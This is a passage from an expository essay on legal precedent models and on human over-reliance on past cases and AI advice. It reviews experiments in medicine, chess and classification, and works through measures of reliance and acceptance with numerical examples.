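The last row shows the main difference between the models. A short reason extends a precedent to more cases. If the court had cited both p1 and p2, the models would agree on all three. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case of the reason model in which the stated reason includes every factor that favored the winner.

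The reason model also restricts how a court may distinguish a precedent. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines a court that let an airline refuse to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was leashed or caged, but the court held that the risk to safety or hygiene outweighed this. A later passenger wants to bring an assistance dog, which is also restrained and poses some risk. The second court may find for this passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal. It may not rely on the dog's restraint, because the first court already held that the risk outweighs restraint. The same rule would suit anyone who rejects an old answer. Their reason should include something the earlier decision did not take into account.

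Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it. They treat a fact that the first court did not rely on as essential to the result, then point out that the new case lacks it. Mullins shows that if courts could always do this, the reason model would reduce to the result model, and the first court's stated reason would have no force of its own. He defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a limited way of overruling a precedent, which needs a different justification from distinguishing it. Decision-support users face a similar danger, because any two cases differ somewhere and a user who dislikes an old answer can easily call one of the differences decisive.

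### What the tests can miss

These tests compare descriptions of cases written by people. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), a factor stands for a typical pattern of facts that gives a reason to find for one side, so somebody has to recognise the pattern. If a clerk doesn't notice that competitors could take the product apart (d2), the clerk will enter {p1, p2; d1, d2} as {p1, p2; d1}, and the precedent will appear to control the new case. An omission from the old record causes the opposite mistake. If the first court considered d2 and still found for the plaintiff, but nobody recorded d2, a later user could distinguish the precedent by citing a fact that the court had already weighed.

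Even careful coding leaves a choice about how general the factors should be. Suppose the defendant in the old case deceived the plaintiff and the defendant in the new one bribed an employee. If deception and bribery are separate factors, the new case lacks one of the factors that favored the plaintiff in the old one. If both count as "improper means", the two cases share that factor. Bench-Capon's *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* reports a result by Canavotto and Horty that confirms this choice can change which cases precedent controls. Some cases are controlled when broader factors are included but not when only the most specific ones are, while others are controlled only when the broader factors are left out. Bench-Capon would use the broader factors to explain decisions but not to determine which precedents bind.

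The old answer may also have been wrong. Neither of Horty's models includes a test of whether the first court decided correctly, and one mistaken decision can make precedents conflict. Suppose the first precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff in {p1, p2, p3; d1}, but a second court finds for the defendant. When another case with exactly those factors comes up, the two precedents require opposite outcomes. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a conflict of this kind. A system that retrieves the nearest neighbour would pick the mistaken decision, because its factors match the new case perfectly.

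Courts have ways to deal with conflicts between past cases. The model in *When Precedents Clash*, for example, includes the court that decided each case and the order of the decisions, which help determine which precedents can bind. A hospital's library of past patients usually has no such ranking, so if two similar patients have different diagnoses, a doctor can't choose between them by checking which came first.

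In some fields, nobody knows enough about causes to do what CASEY did, and Kolodner says this is true of CLAVIER's oven layouts. She writes that someone who judges an answer by past cases makes up for missing knowledge "by assuming that the world is consistent". That may be the best method available, but it supports the answer less strongly than a causal explanation or a test on the new problem would.

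### Following precedent for the sake of consistency

People sometimes have good reason to follow an old answer without asking whether it was right. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended this practice in *Precedent* (1987). He pointed out that a precedent matters only when a judge would otherwise decide differently, because a judge who agrees with the old ruling could reach the same result without it. A judge who follows precedent gives an earlier decision weight because it came earlier, even if it now seems mistaken. This helps courts treat like cases alike, lets people predict what courts will do, and saves judges from reopening every settled question. It also makes some decisions worse than they could have been.

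Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* also justifies precedent by how it helps a group coordinate. These arguments extend to officials who apply shared rules. If a benefits office has decided that a certain kind of rent counts as a housing cost, a clerk who disagrees still has a good reason to apply that decision. Otherwise, a claimant's payment would depend on which clerk handled the file.

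The clerk has to check that the earlier decision applies to the new claim, but does not have to reargue whether it was right. Fairness requires the same treatment only for claims that are alike in the ways that matter, and the clerk has to compare the claims to know whether they are. As Schauer noted, no two events are identical, so calling a new case the same as an old one means judging which differences to ignore. If the new claimant's rent includes meals and the earlier claimant's did not, the clerk has to decide whether that difference matters before relying on the precedent.

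Consistency is a much weaker defence for reusing an old answer in medicine. Two patients with the same disease should usually get the same diagnosis, but only because that diagnosis is true of both. If a doctor misdiagnosed the first patient, giving the second the same diagnosis would be consistent but would help neither patient.

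## Why people accept the old answer without testing it

Tom and Ruth both served the tart without asking whether any guest avoids milk, though asking would have taken a few seconds. The past case may have influenced them, because a resemblance to something familiar can sway people whether or not a computer is involved. The computer may also have contributed, because people tend to trust an aid that has worked before and watch it less closely. Anyone who uses case-based decision support faces both influences, but most experiments isolate one of them, so claims about how they combine rest largely on inference. Some people who skip the check may be right to do so, since checking takes time and can go wrong.

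### Irrelevant resemblances

Experimental support for Kolodner's warning goes back at least to *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. In two of his studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. In a third study, 42 political science students recommended ways to resolve an invented international crisis. Their recommendations changed with irrelevant similarities between the crisis and historical events.

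These were small groups, but the coaches and sportswriters knew football well, so inexperience can't explain the result. A wish to save effort can't easily explain it either. The comparison was no evidence of how well the player would perform, so even a coach in a hurry had no reason to raise the rating because of it.

Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, studied a situation closer to that of a doctor reusing a past diagnosis. They gave 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) a teaching session in which each ECG came with a short description of the patient. The participants then read new ECGs. Some of the new patients resembled patients from the session in their descriptions but had a different diagnosis. The residents diagnosed 46% of the new ECGs correctly when they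 had not seen a similar patient, and 23% when they had. The students did equally well either way.

The residents made the same mistake as Ruth when they accepted the answer from a familiar-sounding past case, though it was wrong for the new one. But they, unlike Ruth, had an ECG in front of them that pointed to the right diagnosis. The researchers had deliberately paired similar patients with different diagnoses. In a clinic, two patients who sound alike will often have the same illness, so remembering the first may help with the second. The experiment shows how much harm a misleading case can do, but it didn't measure how often doctors meet one.

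### Finding a case and judging it

People seem to find past cases differently from how they judge them. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), 30 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind.

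Some of the new stories had the same plot with different characters. In one, a country offers to sell computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises peace. Others had similar characters but a different plot. In one, an eagle gives a hunter feathers in return for his promise not to attack eagles, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with those feathers. The students recalled 78% of the original stories when the characters matched and only 44% when the plots matched. But when they rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other, pairs with matching plots averaged 4.40 out of 5 and pairs with matching characters averaged 2.80.

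Most of these students could therefore tell a sound match from a superficial one when asked. The instructions helped by describing superficial resemblances as a poor basis for a match. People in other fields may find the judgement harder. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Reed in which people sometimes rated a mathematics problem with a similar story as more useful than one with the same underlying structure, perhaps because they did not know enough to recognise the structure.

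A superficial match can also be worse than no match. Gentner and colleagues also describe a study by Ross in which people learned six principles of probability, each through a different story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. They did worse on a test problem when its story resembled one used to teach a principle that didn't apply than when its story was new.

The evidence is less clear on how much a case's underlying structure helps people remember it. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, found that structural similarity mattered about as much as surface similarity for recalling an earlier problem, but only structural similarity affected how well people applied the old solution once they had it. Either way, a person who receives a case from a system still has to judge it.

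Asking people for reasons can make them rate a poor match more highly. In the second experiment of *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999), 128 people rated pairs of stories, and some of them first wrote down the reasons for the rating they were about to give. Those who wrote reasons rated pairs with similar characters but different plots at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for people who did a crossword instead. Both groups rated pairs with matching plots at 3.9.

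What people wrote suggests why, since they listed an average of 27 similarities and only 3.5 differences. In the first experiment, even people who just wrote out one of the stories from memory gave higher ratings than those who did the crossword. Sieck and colleagues think that going over what two stories have in common makes those features stand out more. The researchers asked people for the reasons behind a rating, which is a looser request than asking whether the reasons for an old answer still hold. But a doctor who has to explain why a past patient is relevant could easily do the same and list what the two patients share.

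### Anchors

If the old answer is a number, such as a price, a dose or a prison sentence, it may also act as an anchor, a number that pulls people's own estimates towards it once they have considered it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology and remained large after a correction for unpublished studies. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number.

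Anchoring on the answer to a similar past case is harder to classify as an error than anchoring on a random number, because the past answer is evidence about the new case. For example, a valuer should move some way towards the price of the house next door. The valuer errs by moving further than the similarity between the houses warrants, or by staying close to that price after learning that the neighbour's house has a new roof and this house needs a new one.

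In an experiment with 1,968 participants, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found stronger anchoring when people had another mental task to do at the same time, and weaker anchoring when the anchor was less informative. Incentives made little or no difference, although the meta-analysis had linked them to weaker anchoring. The experiment is probably more reliable on this point because it varied the conditions directly, while the meta-analysis compared studies that may have differed in other ways.

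### Familiar methods

People also keep using a method that has worked, even when a better one is available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness, used a version of his puzzles that shows how they work. Suppose you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and you need 100. You can fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the first jar once, then fill the smallest jar twice:

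127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After solving several water-jar puzzles with the same method, you get jars that hold 23, 49 and 3 units and have to measure out 20. The familiar method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Next you get jars that hold 14, 39 and 8 units and have to measure out 6. The familiar method now gives 9 (39 − 14 − 8 − 8), and only the shorter method, 14 − 8, gives the right amount.

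*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that in Luchins's experiments, over 80% of people who had practised a long method of solving puzzles kept using it when a shorter one also worked. When only the short method worked, 64% of them failed to solve the puzzle, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method.

Good chess players show the same fixation, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked players for the shortest win in a position that could be won with a famous five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. All the players quickly saw the famous sequence, but only half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the next level down, found the shorter win. When the researchers moved one piece so that the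 famous sequence no longer worked, every player found the three-move win.

They also tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the win they had already found. The players believed they were searching and had not decided to save effort, but the familiar answer was guiding where they looked.

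Other experiments show limits to this finding. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, changed the position so that the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided that move and gradually shifted their attention away from it. The cause may also vary with the task. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* concluded that people in its experiments could notice the alternative but were unwilling to explore it, or misunderstood what the problem allowed.

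People can reuse an old answer even when the result is much worse than the best one. A chess player can work out that a move loses because the whole board is visible, but Ruth had no way of seeing that her tart was a blunder until she asked about milk.

### Machine advice

The evidence so far does not depend on where the old answer came from. Research on automation adds reasons why people might check an answer even less when a machine supplies it.

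One reason people accept the old answer without testing it is that they have other things to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's students, for example, had to track a moving target while they watched the gauges. A doctor reading about a past patient may face the same competition for attention when more patients are waiting. On this account, the doctor can miss an error without having any particular faith in the system, because more urgent things need attention.

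Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure in the tumour-cell study described earlier. The pathology experts assessed 20 images on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. To measure how far advice moves someone, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

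The weight given to the advice is 0 if the person ignored it and 1 if they adopted it completely. If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. In a statistical model based on the same idea, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts with a time limit abandoned correct assessments for wrong advice no more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

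Some of this movement was reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, and the AI improved the experts' overall performance. Some of the movement may also have been unrelated to the AI. All the experts had the AI's help in the second round, so the study can't show how much their estimates would have changed in two weeks without it.

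People also learn to trust a system that has worked before. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient safety trade article, cites Parasuraman and Manzey for the view that automation bias depends more on a user's experience with a particular system than on general faith in technology. It also cites a 2007 study for the claim that people are less likely to question a system once they think it is right at least 70% of the time.

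A user's experience can be accurate and still mislead. A doctor may have followed a system's past cases and prescribed the same drug fifty times without trouble, but if none of those patients had kidney disease, those successes are little reason to prescribe it to a patient who does.

Third, people may feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, offers this as one explanation for a surprising result. Fifty-two participants recruited online diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for 12 of the 40 images. Some participants learned that the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus. Others learned that it was life-threatening and they could earn £4.50, but only if they were more accurate.

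The people with more at stake took longer over their decisions with AI advice but were no more accurate, and they made more mistakes on the images where the AI was wrong. People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct first diagnosis despite wrong advice, but only when the stakes were low.

Johnson did not measure how responsible people felt, and suggests that they may have been unsure of their own diagnoses. Both groups rated the task as equally important, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. Still, shared responsibility is a plausible worry for case-based systems, because someone who follows a past case can place some of the responsibility on the system that found it and on the person who made the original decision.

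### When skipping the check makes sense

People may decide that checking an old answer isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar account of over-reliance on AI. According to the summary in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), people weigh the effort of working through an AI system's explanation against the ease of deferring to the system, and they defer if the explanation is hard to verify.

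A simple model shows when that would be a good decision. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the old answer is wrong in 10% of new cases. Checking catches 70% of those errors and leads to the right answer instead. But checking also has a cost besides time, because people sometimes talk themselves out of a right answer. Suppose this happens with 5% of the right answers. If L is the loss from one wrong decision, then

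- checking prevents errors worth 0.10 × 0.70 × L = 0.07L
- checking causes errors worth 0.90 × 0.05 × L = 0.045L

The gain from checking is 0.07L − 0.045L = 0.025L, minus the effort of the check, where L is the loss from a wrong decision. Checking is worthwhile only if that loss is more than 40 times the effort. A diagnosis that could save a life easily meets this condition, but the choice of a side dish probably doesn't.

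The result is sensitive to the numbers, as the table shows.

| Old answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Gain before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 5% | 0.025L |
| 10% | 70% | 8% | −0.002L |
| 30% | 70% | 5% | 0.175L |
| 2% | 70% | 5% | −0.035L |

If people overturn 8% of right answers instead of 5%, checking does slightly more harm than good, even if it takes no time. With the original checking skills, it also does more harm than good when fewer than about one old answer in 15 is wrong. If 30% are wrong, checking helps a great deal, but according to PSQH, people already become less likely to question a system when it is right 70% of the time.

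The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. Serving the tart to Elana makes her ill, while needlessly replacing it deprives the other guests of a good tart. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, checking is far more valuable than the table suggests. A person can also check only some things. The host can just ask about allergies instead of fully comparing the two dinners. Asking is quick and unlikely to make her reject a suitable dish.

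Someone who accepts an old answer without checking it is not necessarily biased, because they may be sensibly saving effort. If so, they should check more when a mistake would be serious, when checking is easy, or when the new case is unusual. The students in Skitka's experiment could check a wrong directive by glancing at a gauge that was always accurate, and doing so would rarely have led them to reject a right answer. They still followed most of the wrong directives. But pressing the wrong button had little consequence for them, so this isn't conclusive evidence of bias.

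Johnson's result is harder to explain as an attempt to save effort. People with more to lose spent more time, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but they followed more of the wrong advice. The chess players' behavior is even harder to explain this way, because they tried to look for a better answer while the familiar one kept their eyes on the wrong part of the board. Their checking took effort and caught very few errors. Cost-benefit reasoning may explain why someone decides not to check, but it can't explain why the old answer makes a check less effective.

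Making the old answer quicker to check should help people who skip the check to save time, but it may do little for people who check and see only what they expect.

### Why a real case may be more persuasive than a recommendation

A system may persuade a doctor more by showing a past patient who recovered on a drug than by only recommending the drug. The past patient gives the doctor many details to compare with the new patient, which a recommendation alone does not. The experiments by Sieck and colleagues suggest that people will mostly notice the details that match, and some of those matches may be as irrelevant as the ones in Gilovich's studies.

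Seeing the past case can also give people a reason to doubt its answer, because some details may not match the new case. A doctor who sees that the past patient was 30 years younger has a reason to hesitate that the recommendation alone would not have provided. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. They asked 26 people to predict incomes and classify short biographies with help from an AI system. The system sometimes showed how much each feature had contributed to its prediction, and sometimes showed two similar examples from its training data, with its prediction and the correct answer for each. People relied on wrong predictions less when they saw the examples than when they saw the features, and with examples they did better than either people or the AI alone.

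Unlike a typical past case, these examples included both the AI's prediction and the correct answer, so a user could see when the system had been wrong about a similar case. Most participants were experienced with machine learning, and they had to think aloud as they worked, which may have made them more careful. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature explanations at helping people decide when to rely on the AI.

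None of these experiments directly tests whether a past case is more persuasive than a bare recommendation. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a prediction, and Gilovich and Hatala did not study recommendations. A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same suggested diagnosis, presented to one group as a bare recommendation and to the other as a past patient's record. Some suggestions would have to be wrong, so that researchers could see which group noticed the errors more often.

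### Novices and experts

Experience usually helps, but it does not remove the problem. Stronger chess players were more likely to find the shorter win, though half of the International Masters still missed it. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Novick in which both expert and novice mathematicians often recalled earlier problems that were only superficially similar, but the experts rejected them more quickly. Their advantage was in judging a case after recalling it, which is also what case-based decision support leaves to its users.

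Experience seems to have a similar effect on reliance on machines. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare caseworkers in which less experienced staff followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff tended to investigate further. But relying less on the machine helps only when it is wrong, and a senior caseworker who ignores a correct risk score makes the opposite mistake, under-reliance.

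In the experiment by Hatala and colleagues, a misleading earlier case halved the residents' accuracy but had no effect on the less experienced students. People may need some knowledge to be misled in this way. A resident may recognise a familiar kind of patient and think of the diagnosis at once, while a student may not make the connection. The students may also have found the ECGs so difficult that their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

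A second ECG experiment, *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation* (1999), included more senior doctors. Thirty final-year students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists read ten ECGs, some with a patient history that suggested the wrong diagnosis. A misleading history reduced accuracy by 25% for residents and 19% for students, but only 5% for cardiologists, compared with no history. The groups were small, so the gap between residents and students may be due to chance. The cardiologists' advantage is larger, and it fits the results from chess and mathematics.

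The participants also reported different features from the same ECG when the history suggested a particular diagnosis. A past case, though different from a patient history, could have the same effect if the doctor sees its diagnosis before looking at the evidence. The doctor would then compare the old diagnosis with a reading of the ECG that it had already influenced.

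## Measuring unjustified acceptance in diagnosis and classification

In 2022, eight medicine sellers from Tanzanian drug shops each diagnosed ten written cases on a tablet. After a seller chose one of four possible conditions, the tablet showed a different one, which a program had picked at random, and presented it as an AI's choice. Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking* that the sellers switched to the program's answer 25% of the time, a rate the researchers consider very high.

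That rate alone doesn't show whether the sellers were wrong to switch. Their own first answers were right only 31% of the time and the program's 27.5%, so switching lost them very little accuracy on average. The interviewer also announced a supposedly correct answer after each case, in a set-up that framed the AI as always right, so the sellers had some reason to trust it. The rate also varied widely between sellers, from one who switched in seven cases out of ten to another who never did.

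Researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, as Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. Some call reliance excessive if people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. Others call it excessive if people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. A third test also takes into account what people would have decided alone. By this test, reliance is excessive if people give up right answers for wrong suggestions more often than they give up wrong answers for right ones.

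### One hundred decisions

Suppose a system retrieves a past case for each of 100 new cases, and every case has two possible answers. The past case's answer is right for 80 of the new cases and wrong for the other 20. The table uses invented numbers to show how many decisions people get right.

| | Old answer right (80 cases) | Old answer wrong (20 cases) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60 | 14 | 74 |
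| With the tool | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Change | +16 | −8 | +8 |

With the tool, people accept the past case's answer in 76 of the 80 cases where it is right and 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, an acceptance rate of 90%. People who accepted all 80 right answers and only 10 wrong ones would have the same rate and get 90 decisions right. The rate would also be 90% if people accepted 70 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, but they would get only 70 decisions right.

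Over-reliance is the share of wrong old answers that people accept, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is the share of right old answers that they reject, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Neither figure measures how the tool changed people's answers. Working alone, people would have given the same wrong answer in 6 of the 20 cases, so the tool added only eight of the 14 errors. Across all 100 cases, they would have agreed with the old answer in 66 without seeing it.

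Two of the tests that Figliè and colleagues list give different results for these people. By the first test, they rely on the tool too much, because they accept 90% of the answers from past cases when only 80% are right. But they pass the second test, because they accept right answers more often (95%) than wrong ones (70%).

Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, but whether the tool helps depends on how often the old answer fits. The tool raises accuracy by 20 percentage points where the old answer is right and lowers it by 40 points where it is wrong. If p is the share of new cases that the old answer fits, then

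change in accuracy = 0.20p − 0.40(1 − p) = 0.60p − 0.40

If people keep accepting old answers at the same rates, accuracy rises by 8 points when 80% of those answers fit, stays the same when two-thirds fit, and falls by 10 points when half fit. An experiment's main result therefore depends partly on how much wrong advice the researchers chose to include, and they often include a lot so that they have enough errors to study.

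Even when 80 of the 100 old answers are right, the tool does more harm than good if each of the eight errors it adds is more than twice as harmful as each of the 16 it prevents.

### Comparing first and final answers

The table shows a net loss of eight right answers among the 20 cases where the old answer is wrong. People may have abandoned eight right answers, or they may have abandoned ten and corrected two wrong ones. To find out, researchers have to record each person's answer before showing them the advice.

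Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, people answered alone, saw the advice and could then change their answer. About half of the 22 used a pair of measures that this design makes possible:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
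- relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

If all the changes in the example went in one direction, relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 6/14, or 43%, so these people usually take right advice but often fail to resist wrong advice.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the advice agree from the start. If a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong and a past patient's record suggests the same one, the doctor keeps it and neither measure counts the error, even though the record may have stopped the doctor from reconsidering.

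Studies also use "over-reliance" for different quantities. The usual definition gives 70% in the example. The formula in the appendix to the review counts only the cases where people changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides by all the cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed. That gives 8/34, or 24%, for the same behaviour, so a reader comparing two studies' over-reliance rates needs to check what each one divided by.

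Chen and colleagues point out that people who have just stated a decision may be less inclined to follow the system. These experiments require a first answer and an ordinary retrieval tool may not, so the experiments could understate how often the tool's users accept a wrong answer from a past case.

### Right decisions without good reasons

None of these measures can distinguish Maria, who asked about milk, from Tom, who was right by luck. In the example, people may have accepted some of the 76 right answers with as little justification as Tom had.

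The wrong old answers give a rough upper limit on how often people copied an answer without checking it. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers, so they copied at most 70% of them without checking. They don't know in advance which old answers are wrong, so they probably skip the check about as often when the old answer is right. At the same rate, they would have copied at most 56 of the 80 right answers without checking. The real number could be much lower, because some people may have checked a wrong answer and missed the problem.

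To measure unjustified acceptance better, researchers need evidence about people's reasons for accepting an answer. They can record which past cases people open, ask them to think aloud, or have experts score their written reasons. Each method can mislead. Someone can open a record without comparing it to the new case, and experiments by Sieck and colleagues suggest that people who write reasons mostly list similarities.

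Another approach is to change one decisive feature of the new case and keep everything else the same, including the past case on the screen. For example, hosts could see the tart dinner alongside two guest lists that differ only in whether a guest is allergic to milk. Maria would serve the tart only to the group without the allergy. Tom would serve it to both, which would show that he doesn't check whether the past menu suits the new guests. His earlier dinner didn't reveal this habit because it happened to turn out well.

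### Past cases shown with a prediction

Of the experiments that showed people similar cases, the one by Chen and colleagues reveals the most about how people used them. Each participant either judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year or classified biographies. They made 16 decisions alone, then made the same 16 again with a model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with feature explanations, and the other eight came with the two nearest neighbours, each labelled with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right about ten and wrong about six.

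| Share of decisions that were right | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Copying the nearest neighbour's true label | 63% | 60% |

People who saw the neighbours did better than they would have by copying the nearest neighbour's label, so they must have done more than copy it.

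People were also better at resisting wrong predictions when they saw neighbours than when they saw feature explanations. Across the two tasks, when a person's first answer was right and the model was wrong, the final answer was right in 24 of 38 decisions with neighbours and 13 of 31 with feature explanations. When the person's first answer and the model were both wrong, the final answer was right in 10 of 40 decisions with neighbours and 3 of 47 with feature explanations. The relative measures would miss this second improvement in the income task, because it has only two possible answers, so a person who starts out wrong agrees with a wrong model.

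However, the neighbours did not help when a person's first answer was wrong and the model was right. People then reached the right answer in 26 of 42 decisions (62%) with neighbours and 25 of 35 (71%) with features.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from seeing that the model had been wrong about both neighbours, which happened only when it was also wrong about the new case. The next table combines the counts from both tasks for the 78 decisions where neighbours were shown and the model was wrong.

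| Model's record on the two neighbours | Decisions | Right alone | Right with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 13 | 9 |

Seeing two similar cases helped people catch the model's errors only when the model had failed on both, which gave them a clear warning about it. In the other 55 decisions, the number of right answers fell from 23 to 14. These counts are small, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as exploratory.

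People could respond to this warning without comparing cases or even reading the profiles. In the income task, someone could follow the model's prediction unless it had failed on both neighbours, in which case they would give the opposite answer. That rule would have been right in 78 of the 104 decisions made with neighbours (75%), compared with 71% for the participants. The participants' accuracy therefore doesn't show that they justified their answers.

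However, some participants clearly compared the cases. One rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues as the biographies of two neighbours who were professors. Another distinguished a precedent, deciding that a neighbour was not similar enough because at that person's age the difference between an associate's degree and a bachelor's degree could matter. The researchers heard this reasoning only because they had asked participants to think aloud.

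Asking people which explanations they preferred was less informative. Eleven participants preferred the feature explanations, but seven of those eleven did better with neighbours.

### Why a larger experiment found less benefit

Chen and colleagues note that in a much larger experiment, similar cases were less helpful than feature explanations for deciding when to rely on a model. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Each person made 32 decisions, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four types of explanation, including nearest neighbours.

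The experiments differed in how examples were chosen. Chen and colleagues took the two nearest cases, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. By their account, Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, and always showed one from the class it predicted and one from a different class. Participants in that experiment therefore could not see the model fail on a similar case. Their examples may also have been less similar to the new case than Chen and colleagues' were, since one had to come from a different class.

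The bottom row of the last table is the closest match to that design, because the model was right about both neighbours. In that row, people were right nine times out of 33, compared with 13 when they worked alone. This fits the idea that people benefited mainly from seeing the model's failures, but doesn't prove it. The experiments also used different tasks, and most participants in the smaller one knew machine learning well. Wang and Yin concluded that the effect of explanations differs greatly between subjects people know well and subjects they don't.

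*Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* favours examples over feature attribution for photographs, based on a study in which 320 lay users and 11 experts identified objects and dog breeds. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that such results may not carry over to every tool, because standard networks often retrieved pictures that did not help people.

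### Retrieved images in medicine

Dermatologists learn from pictures, so skin diagnosis seems well suited to retrieved cases. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) found that the stored images a network retrieved as most similar indicated the diagnosis about as accurately as the network's predicted probabilities. They suggested that the images might help clinicians more than the probabilities.

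Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues tested this in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) with 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with one of several kinds of support. These included a neural network's probability for each diagnosis and a display of the four most similar stored images for each diagnosis, 28 in all.

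The probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the retrieved images did not improve it. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds to answer with the images, 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and 5.6 seconds with neither. They enlarged fewer images as the study went on.

The main problem here seems to have been that people ignored the past cases, not that they accepted old answers too readily. The display showed four images for every diagnosis, so there was no single old answer to copy, and anyone who skipped the comparison had to rely on their own judgement. Such a display is therefore safer than one that recommends a diagnosis, but less useful, at least for busy people who won't study 28 images.

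Other ways of retrieving images may work better. Tschandl and Rinner cite a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues in which tools for refining a search made image retrieval more useful in pathology and increased users' trust in it. But more trust is an improvement only if the retrieved cases warrant it, and Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system that just agrees with them.

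In a newer skin study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed skin images with and without PanDerm, a model that gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the model, and PanDerm alone scored 81%. Clinicians would have done about as well by copying its top diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how many checked it. A 2024 meta-analysis cited in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* covered 12 earlier studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations and found that support from algorithms improved diagnosis, most of all for clinicians who were not dermatologists.

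### Wrong advice without past cases

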